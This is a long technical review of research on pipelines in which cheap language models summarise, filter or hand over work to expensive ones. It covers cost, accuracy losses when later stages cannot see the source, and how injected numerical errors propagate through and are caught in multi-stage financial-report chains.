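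A single curve also averages over documents that compress very differently. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PoC*, trained a small model to predict how much accuracy each text would lose at each level of compression. The user sets a minimum accuracy, and the program compresses the text as far as the prediction allows. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, this raised the average F1 score (which gives credit for partly correct answers) from 49.2 with one curve for all texts to 67.5. It brought no gain on government reports, which the model had to summarise as a whole. Their filter deleted tokens instead of writing summaries, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave the answers, so the size of the gain may not carry over to small summarisers paired with large models. The minimum is also not guaranteed, because the prediction can be wrong.

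### When the summary beats the full text

GPT-4o's 4-point gain on LongHealth is this study's best evidence that filtering can improve answers as well as save money. Summaries from models of about 8 billion parameters also beat the full text on QASPER. The LongHealth records fit easily in GPT-4o's context window, so the gain probably doesn't come from shortening an input that was too long. The summary may help by removing distracting detail, or by splitting the searching and answering between two models.

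The 4 points come from a small sample, though. The researchers drew 20 documents and questions from LongHealth, so 4 points is less than one question. They averaged over repeated runs, which reduces the effect of random variation in the models' outputs, but a different set of questions could give a different result.

*Minions* (Narayan, Biderman and colleagues, 2025) reports similar evidence for a filter that selects text, in this case a keyword search that picked passages from company filings. GPT-4o answered more accurately when given 50 or more of these passages than when given the whole filing.

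He and colleagues also built a simple research assistant. The expensive model divided a topic into eight web searches, cheap models extracted the relevant parts of the results, and the expensive model wrote a report. With 3-billion-parameter cheap models, the system kept 99 percent of "frontier-LM accuracy" at 26 percent of the API cost. With a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model as the cheap model and GPT-4o as the expensive one, the reports scored 2.3 percent higher than those GPT-4o wrote from the unfiltered results, at 28.1 percent of the cost. These figures exclude the searches, which cost 12 cents per task, and treat the cheap models as free because they can run on local hardware.

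"Accuracy" is misleading here because the benchmark rates a report's comprehensiveness, depth, readability and compliance with the instructions, but doesn't check its facts. If a cheap model invented a plausible statistic, the report might even score higher for depth. The result is good evidence that cheap models can gather enough material for a well-rated report, but it gives little indication of how many of their errors end up in it.

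Average accuracy also doesn't show how individual answers changed. A gain of 4 points can mean that the summaries corrected 4 answers in 100 and spoiled none, or that they corrected 14 and spoiled 10. The difference would matter to a hospital, and measuring it requires a paired run, which puts the same questions to the model with and without the filter. An omission that affects one record in 500 would lower accuracy by 0.2 points at most, far too little to notice in a test of this size.

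### Letting the expensive model ask again

In the main experiments above, the cheap model writes one summary and the expensive model has to work from that. Narayan and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the later study, let the expensive model send further requests to the cheap one. The cheap model runs on the user's computer, while the expensive model, GPT-4o, runs in the cloud and never reads the document itself.

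The Minions paper compares two protocols for pairing a cheap model with GPT-4o. In Minion, the two models chat until GPT-4o is ready to answer. In MinionS, GPT-4o writes a short program that cuts the document into chunks and attaches simple instructions to each, such as "Extract the total revenue for FY2015, abstain if not present." The cheap model runs these jobs in parallel, and for each one it either abstains or returns an answer with an explanation and a citation. The program discards the abstentions, and GPT-4o uses the rest to answer or to plan another round.

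The tests used longer inputs than the later study did. Each LongHealth question came with the records of ten other patients, about 120,000 tokens in all. With an 8-billion Llama model as the cheap model, the results were:

| Set-up | FinanceBench | LongHealth | QASPER | Average | Cloud cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o reads everything | 82.6% | 74.8% | 59.8% | 72.4% | $0.233 |
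| Llama answers alone | 32.6% | 46.8% | 53.8% | 44.4% | $0 |
| Chat (Minion) | 80.4% | 63.5% | 45.0% | 63.0% | $0.008 |
| Small jobs (MinionS) | 80.4% | 74.0% | 58.2% | 70.9% | $0.042 |

The chat costs about 3 percent as much as having GPT-4o read everything, and the small jobs cost 18 percent as much. Narayan and colleagues report that the chat recovers 87 percent of GPT-4o's performance and the small jobs recover 97.9 percent. On a stricter measure, which counts only the improvement over Llama alone, the chat closes 66 percent of the gap to GPT-4o and the small jobs close 95 percent.

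On QASPER, Llama scored 53.8 percent by itself and 45.0 percent in the chat with a much stronger model. Llama had the same papers both times, so adding the stronger model made the answers worse. On company filings, the chat did as well as the small jobs at about an eighth of the price. A pipeline's owner can't assume that the hand-over is worth it without testing the cheap model alone on the same task.

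The researchers looked for the chat's weaknesses in two small experiments with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The model's accuracy fell from 70 percent on requests with one part to 15 percent on requests with four, and from 59 to 46 percent when the text was lengthened from about 500 tokens to 65,000. MinionS avoids both problems by giving the cheap model one simple instruction and a short chunk at a time. When the full system used this smaller Llama model, the chat averaged 51.8 percent and MinionS averaged 66.2, so the protocol seems to matter more when the cheap model is weaker.

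Small jobs introduce their own errors. If the cheap model abstains on the one chunk that holds the answer, GPT-4o receives nothing from that chunk, and the omission is hard to spot. If the cheap model answers from an irrelevant chunk, GPT-4o has to reject a false positive. Running each job several times improved accuracy, but beyond 16 repetitions accuracy began to fall, which the researchers attribute to the noise among so many replies.

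Raising the limit on conversation rounds from one to five also improved the chat's average accuracy by 8.5 points when a Llama 3.2 model ran on the user's computer. He et al. later tried three rounds between a 3-billion and a 405-billion Llama model. Their mutual-information score rose in the second round but not in the third. This is weak evidence for stopping at two, because the score can miss the kind of detail that a third question might recover. The expensive model can also request a missing detail only if it detects that something may be missing.

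The savings shrink when the cheap model also runs in the cloud. Suppose the program gives Haiku 5.5 ten instructions for every chunk of a 120,000-token document. Haiku then reads 1.2 million tokens, which costs 12 cents. Passing 19,000 tokens to Opus 5.5, about what GPT-4o received per LongHealth question, costs another 8 cents. Opus could read the whole document itself for 48 cents. Counting only input, the pipeline therefore costs about 40 percent as much as using Opus alone, instead of 18 percent.

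### Do the results hold for newer models?

Most of the models in both Stanford studies date from 2024 or early 2025 and don't reason at length before they reply. In He and colleagues' first tests with reasoning models from the Qwen 3 family, larger summarisers were again more accurate. *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (2026) offers some broader support. Larger models generally wrote more complete and more faithful summaries than smaller models of the same kind, though small reasoning models matched large non-reasoning models on completeness. The study evaluated only the summaries and didn't test whether a second model could answer questions from them.

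Other recent work studies compaction, in which an agent's working history is summarised. In the test closest to a commercial pairing of a cheap model with an expensive one, *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) used Claude Haiku 4.5 to write summaries for Claude Opus 4.6. On PaperBench, where agents try to reproduce published machine-learning research, accuracy stayed within the baseline's confidence interval. This is encouraging, but agents have an advantage over a model that must answer from a summary alone, because they can often reopen the source file to find a detail the summary left out.

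However, access to the source didn't always help. When the researchers in the same study saved the agent's earlier context to a file so that nothing was lost, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 stayed near their baselines, but GPT-5.3-Codex fell from 0.38 to about 0.24.

*Beyond Token Savings* (2026) reports a much larger loss from using smaller summarisers. A Qwen agent solved 53.3 percent of its programming tasks when it wrote its own summaries, 37.3 percent when Qwen3.5-9B wrote them and 28.0 percent when Gemma-4-12B did. Under a second policy, which combined summaries with another way of shortening the history, the figures were 68.0, 62.7 and 66.7 percent. With only 25 tasks, the exact differences are uncertain, but performance under the first policy seems to depend far more on which model writes the summaries. Neither smaller summariser reduced the average time per task.

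The Stanford experiments on question answering usually gave the cheap model the question. *Evaluating Context Compaction on the Questions That Come Later* (2026) tests what happens when the summariser doesn't have it. GPT-6 Luna answered hidden questions from summaries a quarter as long as the original paragraphs. It scored 3.3 points higher with general summaries by GPT-6.1 Sol than with those by Qwen3.8 Flash, and 3.9 points higher when both had written summaries for a different question. Sol used more of the permitted length, so its longer summaries may explain part of the gain.

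A larger summariser doesn't always improve the final result. In *Cost-efficient generative AI summarization for scalable automated essay scoring in educational assessment* (2026), GPT-5 preserved slightly more of the students' essays than GPT-5 mini, but scores based on GPT-5 mini's summaries agreed slightly better with human markers. The second stage was a scoring system built on numerical features of the text, not a larger language model. GPT-5 nano, the smallest of the three, lost the most content from the best and most complex essays. An average over all essays would partly hide that loss.

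Some evidence even suggests that larger filters distort more. *When Less is More* (2026) tested compressors of 0.6 to 90 billion parameters, which turned text into a short series of numerical codes from which an 8-billion-parameter Llama model reconstructed it. The researchers planted false statements, such as "Einstein was born in France", and checked whether they survived. At sixteenfold compression, a 3-billion-parameter Llama compressor preserved 82 percent of the altered facts, while a 90-billion-parameter one preserved only 65 percent. The larger models more often replaced what the text said with what they had learned in training. This difference barely showed up in standard measures of overlap with the original.

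This doesn't contradict the Stanford result, because the summarisers there had at most 30 billion parameters, far fewer than 90 billion, and wrote ordinary prose, in which a model can copy a surprising fact word for word. Whether large models also overwrite such facts in prose summaries is an open question. The question matters for anomaly detection, where the filter is usually meant to find the surprising fact.

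## What the hand-over costs when every stage is the same model

When a small model summarises a source for a larger one and the larger model answers wrongly, the summariser may have been too weak to recognise what mattered. The answer may also depend on details that almost any short summary would omit, whichever model wrote it. The Stanford experiments vary the summariser's size, so they can't fully separate these two causes. A cleaner test uses the same model at every stage and varies only whether the later stages can see the source.

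A preprint from September 2026 reports such a test on 21 open-weight models from nine organisations, with 1 to 24 billion parameters. Each model passes its output only to further calls to itself, so no expensive model is involved. The preprint defines the "decomposition tax" as the accuracy a pipeline loses when its later stages can't see the source.

### The same pipeline with and without the source

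The sources are 200 mathematics problems from GSM-Hard (school word problems with awkward numbers) and 200 from MATH-500 (mostly competition problems). In the main pipeline, the first call lists the numerical quantities in the problem, the second writes the arithmetic expressions, the third solves them and the fourth formats the answer.

The researchers ran every problem through two versions of this pipeline. In one, each stage receives only the previous stage's output. In the other, it receives the original problem as well. The model, the stages, their instructions and the limit on output length stay the same, so the difference in accuracy is the price of hiding the problem. Gemma 3 12B paid the most, on MATH-500:

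| Set-up | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Four stages, each sees only the previous output | 15.0% |
| Four stages, each also sees the problem | 55.5% |
| One call that does everything | 79.5% |

Hiding the problem lowered the score by 40.5 points. Showing it again closed 63 percent of the gap between the pipeline and the single call, which is also the median across all cases where the single call had a clear lead. The pipeline still scored 24 points lower than the single call when every stage could see the problem. Even with the problem shown, this pipeline design beat the single call in only 17 of 104 comparisons, so it is useful here for measurement, but splitting short problems like these is a poor way to get better answers.

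Other models lost less, but on this pipeline the loss was still clearly above zero for 17 of 20 models on MATH-500 and 16 of 20 on GSM-Hard. The researchers ran 118 tests of this loss across all pipeline designs. Seventy stayed significant after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results, and 54 after Holm's stricter correction, which limits the chance of any false positive.

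Their strictest quality rule leaves 84 tests, with 43 and 37 survivors. It excludes the Gemma result because one stage returned nothing on 2 of the 200 problems, but the missing outputs hardly matter because they can shift the loss by one point at most. Chance variation in the models' outputs doesn't explain the losses either. When the researchers repeated the MATH-500 test on Qwen 2.5 7B with 20 random seeds, the average loss was 39.2 points, compared with 38.0 in the original run.

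An earlier experiment found a much smaller loss. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) had a Claude model break questions into subquestions. Average accuracy on four question-answering tasks was 85.6 percent when the model answered the subquestions in one context and 81.8 percent when it answered each in a fresh one. The model sometimes wrote subquestions that couldn't be answered without the missing context. The two set-ups also differed in the number of calls, so the 3.8-point difference doesn't measure only the effect of hiding the context.

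### Content, not length

A stage that sees the problem again also has more text to read, and a longer prompt might change a model's behaviour whatever it contains. To test this, the researchers gave three models a placebo on GSM-Hard, a copy of the problem with at most one word left visible. The placebo supplied at least 60 percent of the extra tokens. Accuracy fell by half a point to one point.

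Leaving half the words visible didn't help either, although the researchers had predicted a substantial recovery. With three quarters of the words visible, the three models recovered 40, 31 and 15 percent of the loss. A word problem with a quarter of its words missing is often unsolvable, which would explain the limited recovery. Some other tasks need less of the text. For example, a doctor can often answer a question about a patient from one paragraph of the file.

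One other explanation remains, which is that the difference may come from the extra tokens. The experiment didn't give the pipeline without the problem an equal number of extra tokens to use on something helpful, such as a second attempt.

### What the filter's instruction leaves out

Take an invented problem. Ana has 12 more stamps than Ben, and together they have 60. How many does Ana have?

If the first stage has to list the numerical quantities, it can do the job perfectly and pass on "12 stamps, 60 stamps". The next stage might subtract and get 48, or add and get 72, and nothing in the message shows that both are wrong. Now suppose the instruction also asks for "every relationship stated between them". The message becomes "Ana has 12 more stamps than Ben; Ana and Ben have 60 together", from which the next stage can work out that Ben has 24 and Ana 36. (It still has to know whose stamps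 the problem asked about, so the message should carry the question too.)

Adding that clause reduced the loss on all nine models the researchers tested this way on MATH-500. They also compared lists with prose. In a three-stage pipeline, Gemma 3 12B lost 36.5 points when one stage passed on only a list of quantities, and 4.5 when it passed on quantities and their relationships in prose. With only one of the two changes, either adding relationships or switching to prose, the loss was between 7.0 and 11.5 points. Either change alone therefore removed most of the loss for this model, perhaps because it's hard to write a sentence about two numbers without saying how they are related.

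The case for prose is weaker than the Gemma figures suggest. Across the nine models, asking for relationships added 6.3 points on average and prose added 5.2, and two of the models did no better with prose. A single comparison of 200 problems can detect only differences of about 5.5 points or more. The effects of wording were also hard to predict from the content. Rewriting every instruction without mathematical vocabulary removed most of the three-stage loss on MATH-500 but none of the four-stage loss.

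Lists can also fail because the model formats them incorrectly. *Two Calls Beat Five Agents* (2026) tested a 7-billion-parameter model that had to pass messages in JSON, a strict format for structured data. It reports that 30 to 40 percent of these messages were malformed, with missing brackets or stray commentary. The program forwarded the fragments as plain text to the next stage, which no longer had the original question. Plain numbered steps almost always worked. Software that forces a model's output into valid JSON would prevent the missing brackets, but a valid list can still omit how Ana's stamps relate to Ben's.

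The same choice comes up when a filter summarises a finished piece of work. Kwon (2026), in *Reclaim Evaluation*, compares notes of equal length that keep either a conclusion or the figures behind it. In one example, a customer buys 7 notebooks at $4 each and 9 pens at $2 each. The model accepts a false claim that the pens come to $27, so it concludes that the total is $55. Someone later points out that the pen figure is wrong but doesn't give the right one. A model can recalculate and get $46 if its note has the line items, but not if the note contains only "$55", even when that note is padded with filler.

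In Kwon's results, stronger models did better than weak ones when the note kept only some of the figures, with a recovery rate up to 46 percentage points higher. Weak and strong models both recovered the answer when the note kept all the figures, and both failed when it kept none. A better expensive model therefore helps little if the filter passes on only its conclusions.

The output form also affects the receiving model. Some models declined to answer when the figures were missing, but when Kwon made them fill in a field with no option to decline, they repeated the wrong value in 72 to 100 percent of cases. They never gave that value when they had no note. This is another reason to give the expensive model a separate reply to use when the summary doesn't cover a fact.

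An instruction to keep the figures is easy to write but works less reliably than a hand-built note. When a weak model wrote the notes, the instruction allowed recovery in 49 to 88 percent of cases. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) compares the prompts that agents use to summarise their own history, which already differ between products. Anthropic's is a general request for the current state, next steps and lessons learned, while the one in Pi, a coding agent, has a fixed section for constraints and preferences.

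### When the filter passes on only a score

Some filters pass on a probability, which is even shorter than a list. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) shows how this can destroy all the useful information even if every probability is correct.

Suppose one agent knows which of two connector types a customer ordered and another knows which type arrived. Each type is equally likely. If each agent reports only the chance that the two match, both have to report 50 percent whatever they saw. Write *Y* for whether the connectors match, *U* for what the agents know and *P* for the probabilities they report. The information lost is the extra uncertainty about *Y* that remains when the reader has *P* instead of *U*:

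*H*(*Y* | *P*) − *H*(*Y* | *U*) = 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

That test had only one bit of information to find. Chu and Shen ran a harder version with several product specifications, using the same model in every role. Combining the agents' probabilities with a formula gave 44 correct answers out of 60, while forwarding the specifications to a final model gave 60.

Probabilities are enough when the agents have independent evidence about the same thing. With three separate sensors on one machine, correctly combining their reports lost nothing. But a cheap model that scores hospital records one at a time might give a low risk score to a prescription in one record and to an allergy in another. An expensive model that receives only the scores can't discover that the patient is allergic to the prescribed drug.

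### Which stage should see the source again

Showing the source to every stage is simple if the source is short, but an owner would rather show a long source only once. "The Decomposition Tax" tests where to show it, using pipelines with one hand-over that condenses the problem and one that preserves its content.

Showing the problem to the stage after the lossy hand-over worked better than showing it to the stage before, on all seven models and both benchmarks. The earlier placement was worse than no repair on all seven models on MATH-500 and on three of the seven on GSM-Hard. It doesn't help much because anything the stage recovers from the problem must still pass through the lossy hand-over, but the reason it does harm is less obvious.

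When a cheap model summarises the source for an expensive one, the summary loses information, so the expensive model, rather than the cheap one, should re-read the source. The cheap model may correct mistakes by checking its summary against the source, but this check can't restore details it was instructed to leave out.

Longer chains are less predictable, as the researchers learned when a rule of their own failed. They predicted that a stage would suffer from a condensed message if it had to build on that message, but not if it was free to work things out afresh. They sealed this prediction before running a pipeline that contained both kinds of stage, each after an identical condensing hand-over. The table gives the points gained by showing the problem to that stage alone:

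| Model | Stage that must build on the message | Stage free to start afresh |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.0 | 27.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 9.0 | 46.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.0 | 24.5 |
| Phi-4 | 3.0 | 3.5 |

Under the rule, the numbers in the last column should have been close to zero, but the free stage gained more on every model. In a second pipeline, where every hand-over was supposed to carry enough information, showing the problem should have had no effect. Accuracy instead rose by 6.0 to 10.5 points on three models and fell by 8.5 points on the fourth.

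The stage that does the hardest reasoning may need the source most. But in the first pipeline the free stage was also the one that solved the problem, so the test can't separate the two explanations. An owner has to find out by experiment which later stage should see the source, showing it to one at a time and comparing the results. For a four-stage pipeline that means three extra runs on the same items, because the first stage already has the source.

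### When the cheap model's work gets in the way

The remaining 24-point gap between Gemma's repaired pipeline and its single call suggests that having the source isn't always enough. *The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap with real pairs of cheap and expensive models. Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.6 Luna started fixing a software fault, and Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.6 Sol took over partway. The expensive model could always read the code itself, but it received varying amounts of the cheap model's record, meaning its earlier reasoning, commands and results.

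| Set-up | Haiku and Opus: solved | Cost per task | Luna and Sol: solved | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap model alone | 60.7% | $0.40 | 58.7% | $0.06 |
| Expensive model gets the full record | 69.2% | $1.61 | 67.5% | $0.36 |
| Expensive model gets the cheap model's summary | 71.8% | $0.75 | 68.8% | $0.27 |
| Expensive model gets the edited files but no record | 72.4% | $0.81 | 79.7% | $0.50 |
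| Expensive model alone | 79.2% | $0.72 | 83.7% | $0.47 |

With the full record, the expensive model recovered less than half of its advantage over the cheap one. It did better without any record, and the difference was large with Sol. For the Claude pair, abandoning Haiku's attempt and starting again with Opus would have cost $0.90 in total, far less than letting Opus continue from the record.

The cheap models here had edited files and pursued wrong ideas rather than acting as filters, which probably misleads a successor more than a bad summary does. Still, the result is evidence against assuming that an expensive model will ignore a cheap model's mistakes once it has the source. It may be better to have the expensive model interpret the relevant passage before it sees the summary, though Ganz and colleagues didn't test that. A predecessor's record can also help. When Opus started and Haiku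 finished, Haiku solved 65.6 percent of the tasks with Opus's record and 60.9 percent without it.

### From short problems to long sources

A 40-point loss is a poor forecast for a cheap summariser that feeds an expensive model, because a mathematics problem is a few sentences long and nearly every detail counts, whereas most of a hospital archive is irrelevant to any one question. The only other task measured cleanly in the decomposition-tax study was a puzzle about the last letters of words. Two Qwen models ran it in two pipeline designs, and the effect of hiding the source ranged from a 5.0-point gain in accuracy to a 7.5-point loss, compared with losses of 15.5 to 27.0 points on MATH-500.

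A strong second model may guess the missing relationship more often than another copy of Gemma would, but it can't recover Ana's 36 stamps from "12, 60" except by luck. Newer models of similar size still have the problem. Gemma 4 12B lost 37.0 points, and placing the source after the lossy hand-over helped all three of the newest models tested. The researchers share their code and data only on request, so outsiders can't readily check these figures.

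The repair also costs more when sources are long. If Opus 5.5 re-reads a whole 120,000-token file, that costs 48 cents and the filter saves nothing. Reading only two passages of 2,000 tokens each costs 1.6 cents, but something has to direct the model to the right passages.

On the other hand, a long source can make the hand-over worth its cost. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, had gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, keep the running balance of a ledger in which each transaction took up about 400 tokens. One version worked through the ledger in a single growing conversation. The other started a fresh conversation after every five transactions, with a short note from the previous one. The same model did all the work in both. These are the shares of ledgers that ended with the right balance:

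| Transactions | One conversation | Fresh start with a note |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49% | 64% |
| 50 | 4% | 18% |
| 100 | 0% | 10% |

In the single conversation, the model got 2.7 percent of transactions wrong while the context was below 2,000 tokens and 71 percent wrong once it exceeded 36,000. By contrast, each hand-over reduced the chance of getting the next five transactions right by an estimated 3.5 percent, though the data are also consistent with no reduction.

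The notes did so well because Anchan and Sen knew exactly what information to include. Some transactions cancelled an earlier one identified only by its number, but the earlier one was never more than twelve steps back. Each note contained the balance, every sum still on hold and the last twelve transactions. People building a filter for an archive can rarely be this sure what information later questions will require.

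Anchan and Sen also derive a rule for when splitting pays. For each step, take the negative logarithm of its chance of success, and suppose that this rises by λ for every token of context. Each step adds *k* tokens, a note has *s* tokens, and a hand-over adds a loss of *h* on the same logarithmic scale. If a fresh agent takes over after every step, splitting wins once the number of steps exceeds

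2(*h* + λ*s*) / (λ*k*).

With the illustrative values *k* = 400, *s* = 300, λ = 0.000005 and *h* = 0.02, the threshold is 21.5, so splitting is worthwhile from 22 steps. If a careless note raises *h* to 0.10, so that about one hand-over in ten spoils the work, splitting is worthwhile only from 102 steps. If a model works equally well at any length, λ is zero and splitting is never worthwhile. Tran and Kiela's theorem covers this case. An expensive model with a flatter curve than gpt-oss-20b would need a longer task before splitting was worthwhile.

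The receiving model can sometimes avoid re-reading by first sending a request for what it needs. In another of Chu and Shen's tests, one agent had a table of 16 or 64 entries and another had a question about one of them. With messages limited to 64 tokens, two Qwen models answered 74 of 100 questions when the agent with the table had to send what fitted before receiving the question, and all 100 when the question came first. When the table was written compactly enough to fit, sending the question first brought no advantage.

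The reader can still make mistakes when it receives the whole table. Given the complete compact table with 1,024 entries, the larger Qwen model got 3 of 25 answers wrong until Chu and Shen allowed it eight times as many tokens for reasoning. Asking first also depends on how well the model asks. A small Gemma 4 model left the question out of 32 of its 50 requests and got 35 answers right, slightly fewer than the 37 it got right when it simply received whatever part of the table fitted.

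## A wrong figure passed through four stages

A cheap model can also pass on a wrong detail, and later stages may build on it. *The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, follows such details through a chain of four models that writes financial reports.

One example uses Boeing's cost of goods sold, which was $63.1 billion. Suppose the first model, the Researcher, reports $71.2 billion. The Analyst calculates from this figure that costs rose 8.3 percent over the year. The Writer describes the rise as "significant cost headwinds" and attributes it to supply chain disruptions. The Reviewer, which has no source documents, approves the text as sound analysis.

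If costs rose 8.3 percent to $71.2 billion, they were about $65.7 billion the year before. The true figure of $63.1 billion would then be a fall of 4 percent, so the report explains an increase that never happened. Anyone with the filing could check the Researcher's figure against a single line. Checking the growth rate takes two years' figures and a calculation, and it's hard to say how anyone would check "headwinds".

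The Writer's sentence still contains the $71.2 billion, so a reader with the filing could check that number as easily at the end as at the start.

### How the experiment worked

In the first experiment, GPT-4o-mini ran all four stages, and no expensive model took part in the chain. The Researcher extracted figures from company filings, the Analyst computed changes and ratios from the Researcher's output, the Writer produced a narrative of 300 to 500 words, and the Reviewer checked only whether the text was consistent with itself. The assignments came from 140 of the 150 questions in FinanceBench, because the other ten had no numbers to alter.

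After the Researcher finished, a program altered two or three of its figures per question, 346 in all, a technique called error injection. The program changed dollar amounts and other large numbers by 15 to 40 percent, and percentages by 3 to 12 percentage points. The Boeing figure is off by only 12.8 percent, so it is presumably an illustration rather than one of the 346.

Two detectors then checked the output of every stage. One was GPT-4o, which acted as an auditor without access to the filings and flagged whatever looked suspicious. The other was an ordinary program that compared the numbers with reference values.

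| Output of | GPT-4o without the source | Number check with reference values | At least one of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

The biggest loss came when the Analyst turned figures into calculations. The Reviewer changed little, and the number check found slightly more errors after its review than before.

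GPT-4o checked the last two outputs for errors and found about half of them. This is the closest the study comes to testing an expensive model that receives only what cheap models have written. Because GPT-4o had no other task, a model that also had to write an answer would probably find fewer.

### Hidden errors and vanished errors

In the final report, neither detector found 82 of the 346 errors (23.7 percent). Singh and Pawar describe these errors as surviving undetected, but some may not have survived. If the Writer leaves the cost figure out of the narrative, the detectors have nothing to flag, and the error still counts as undetected. In a later experiment with a different model running the stages, 39.3 percent of the false figures dropped out of the final report without any check. Singh and Pawar do not report how many of the 82 dropped out this way.

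A false conclusion can also stay in the report after the figure behind it is gone. If the Writer drops the $71.2 billion but keeps the claim about headwinds, a search for the figure won't find the error. The survival rates below are based on numerical matching, so they probably miss errors of this kind.

Singh and Pawar call the loss of checkability nearly irreversible, which fits most of the 82 errors. The detectors lost 37 of them at the Analyst's stage and 31 at the Writer's, and never found them again. But the detectors also missed 30 errors at one stage and found them at a later one, including 13 missed in the Writer's text and found in the Reviewer's. A calculation can sometimes expose a bad input. For example, if the false cost is higher than the company's revenue, the Analyst will compute a negative margin, which looks odd for a profitable company.

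### Why a plausible amount gets through

Singh and Pawar also gave the Researcher's altered output to four other models, again without the source. At this point the false figures were still plain numbers.

| Model | All errors found | Dollar amounts | Percentages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 51.4% | 49.3% | 71.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72.5% | 69.6% | 98.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 75.7% | 71.1% | 95.9% |
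| Qwen3.5 397B | 87.0% | 85.6% | 98.0% |

False percentages are easy to spot because a margin or growth rate that is several points off often looks absurd. But a cost of $71.2 billion looks as reasonable for Boeing as $63.1 billion. If neither the text nor anything the model remembers favours the true amount over the false one, the model can't tell the two apart, so it can flag more false amounts only by also flagging more true ones.

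A detection rate therefore means little without a false-alarm rate, and Singh and Pawar give none for GPT-4o or the other models. Let *u* be the share of errors that the model can't tell from correct figures, and *f* the share of correct figures that it flags. Even if the model finds every other error, its detection rate is at most

1 − *u*(1 − *f*).

At GPT-4o's 72 percent, *u* can be as high as 28 percent if the model never flags a correct figure, and as high as 56 percent if it flags half of the correct figures.

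High false-alarm rates are common in this kind of work. *FinVerBench* (Panda, 2026) tested whether models could find numerical inconsistencies in the financial statements of large American companies. In nine of 14 complete runs, including those with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, the model flagged 95 to 100 percent of the clean statements. The prompt was part of the cause, because it listed sums that hold only if a statement shows every item, and these statements left some out. Under the same prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 flagged none of the 43 clean statements and found all 62 errors, but it found only 79 percent of them once Panda rounded the altered figures to match the others. Singh and Pawar don't mention whether their altered figures stood out in this way.

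GPT-4o itself has a poor record at flagging errors. He, Gu and colleagues planted errors in Chinese financial documents for *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026). GPT-4o found 52 to 79 percent of them, depending on the kind of error, but only 28 to 43 percent of its flags were right. Human reviewers found 44 to 61 percent, and about five in six of their flags were right. The scoring was strict, counting a flag only if it also named the right type of error.

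A reader without the source can still catch a figure that disagrees with other figures. Panda wrote a program that checks 15 accounting relationships, such as whether net income is the same in two statements. The program caught every error that broke a link between statements but only 53 percent of errors overall. At its strictest setting, whether it caught an error depended on which figure was wrong, regardless of the error's size.

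The next model can detect a false cost if the Researcher also passes on revenue and gross profit, because the three figures won't fit together. If it receives only the cost, it has nothing to compare it with. An owner who tells a cheap filtering model to be as brief as possible is therefore also telling it to remove the redundant figures that could expose its mistakes.

Such comparisons may partly explain Qwen's 85.6 percent on dollar amounts. Memorization may also contribute, because the accounts of large listed companies are public and a large model has probably been trained on many of them. If so, the rate would be lower on a company's private documents.

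Singh and Pawar project that Qwen would find only 60 to 65 percent of the errors in the final report. They did not run that test. The projection assumes that Qwen's detection would decline along the chain as GPT-4o's did.

### Checks between the stages

In the third experiment, Gemini 2.5 Flash ran all four stages, again with 346 planted errors. Singh and Pawar compared a chain without checks, a chain with one check after the Reviewer, and a chain with a check at each of the three hand-overs. The checks were programs that compared numbers without calling a model. When a check between stages found a false figure, it gave the next model the correct one.

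| Result | No check | Check at the end | Checks between stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| False figures still in the final report | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| False figures corrected | 26.6% | 26.3% | 54.0% |
| Reports free of planted errors | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Quality score, 1 to 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

The checks between stages clearly work. Of the 346 errors, 163 survived without checks but not with them, and only 9 did the reverse. (The paper's appendix prints these two labels the wrong way round, as its own totals show.)

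Singh and Pawar conclude that "when you verify matters more than whether you verify." Their comparison doesn't support this, because the end check ran after the last model had finished and no later stage rewrote the report, so the check could not correct anything. The chain with the end check was in effect a second run of the unchecked chain, and the 2.3-point difference between them (eight errors) is most likely chance.

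The quality scores support the same conclusion. The chain with no check and the chain with the end check wrote their reports by the same method, yet their scores differ by 0.28. Singh and Pawar worry that the checks lowered quality by 0.51, measured against the chain with the end check. Against the chain with no check, the loss is 0.23, which is small enough to be variation between runs. The checks may still have lowered quality somewhat. In 87 of the 266 cases where a check caught a false figure, the next model removed it without putting in the right one, which left a gap. The evaluator also scored the reports without knowing the true figures, so a fluent report about headwinds that did not exist could score well.

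Unlike the others, the winning chain had three checks, ran them earlier, and let a later model act on what they found. A fair test of timing would add a fifth stage after the end check to rewrite the report with the corrections. Timing would probably still matter, since the number check in the first experiment found 91.9 percent of the errors in the Researcher's output but only 67.1 percent in the final report. But if the end check found two thirds of the errors and the fifth stage could correct them, far fewer than 58.4 percent should remain.

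*Catch It Where It Happens* (Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer, 2026) comes closer to separating detection from correction. While a single model works through a mathematics problem, a program evaluates each equation the model writes. If an equation is false, the program discards everything after it, adds a short note about the mismatch and lets the model continue. The researchers also ran the check on finished answers, which it could not change. The share of answers flagged differed by no more than two percentage points between the two setups. Accuracy on the flagged answers was 6.0 to 10.2 points higher when the model received the notes.

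So the gain came from acting on the flags. The program interrupted 53 percent of the answers from the largest model, Qwen3-30B, but the model's overall accuracy rose by only 5.6 points, so most flagged answers were not rescued. Elimelech and colleagues didn't compare early correction with late correction, so the question about timing remains open. Their check also wouldn't have helped with Boeing, because it tests whether an equation holds by itself, and the Analyst divided correctly but used a false number.

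### What the checks compared the figures with

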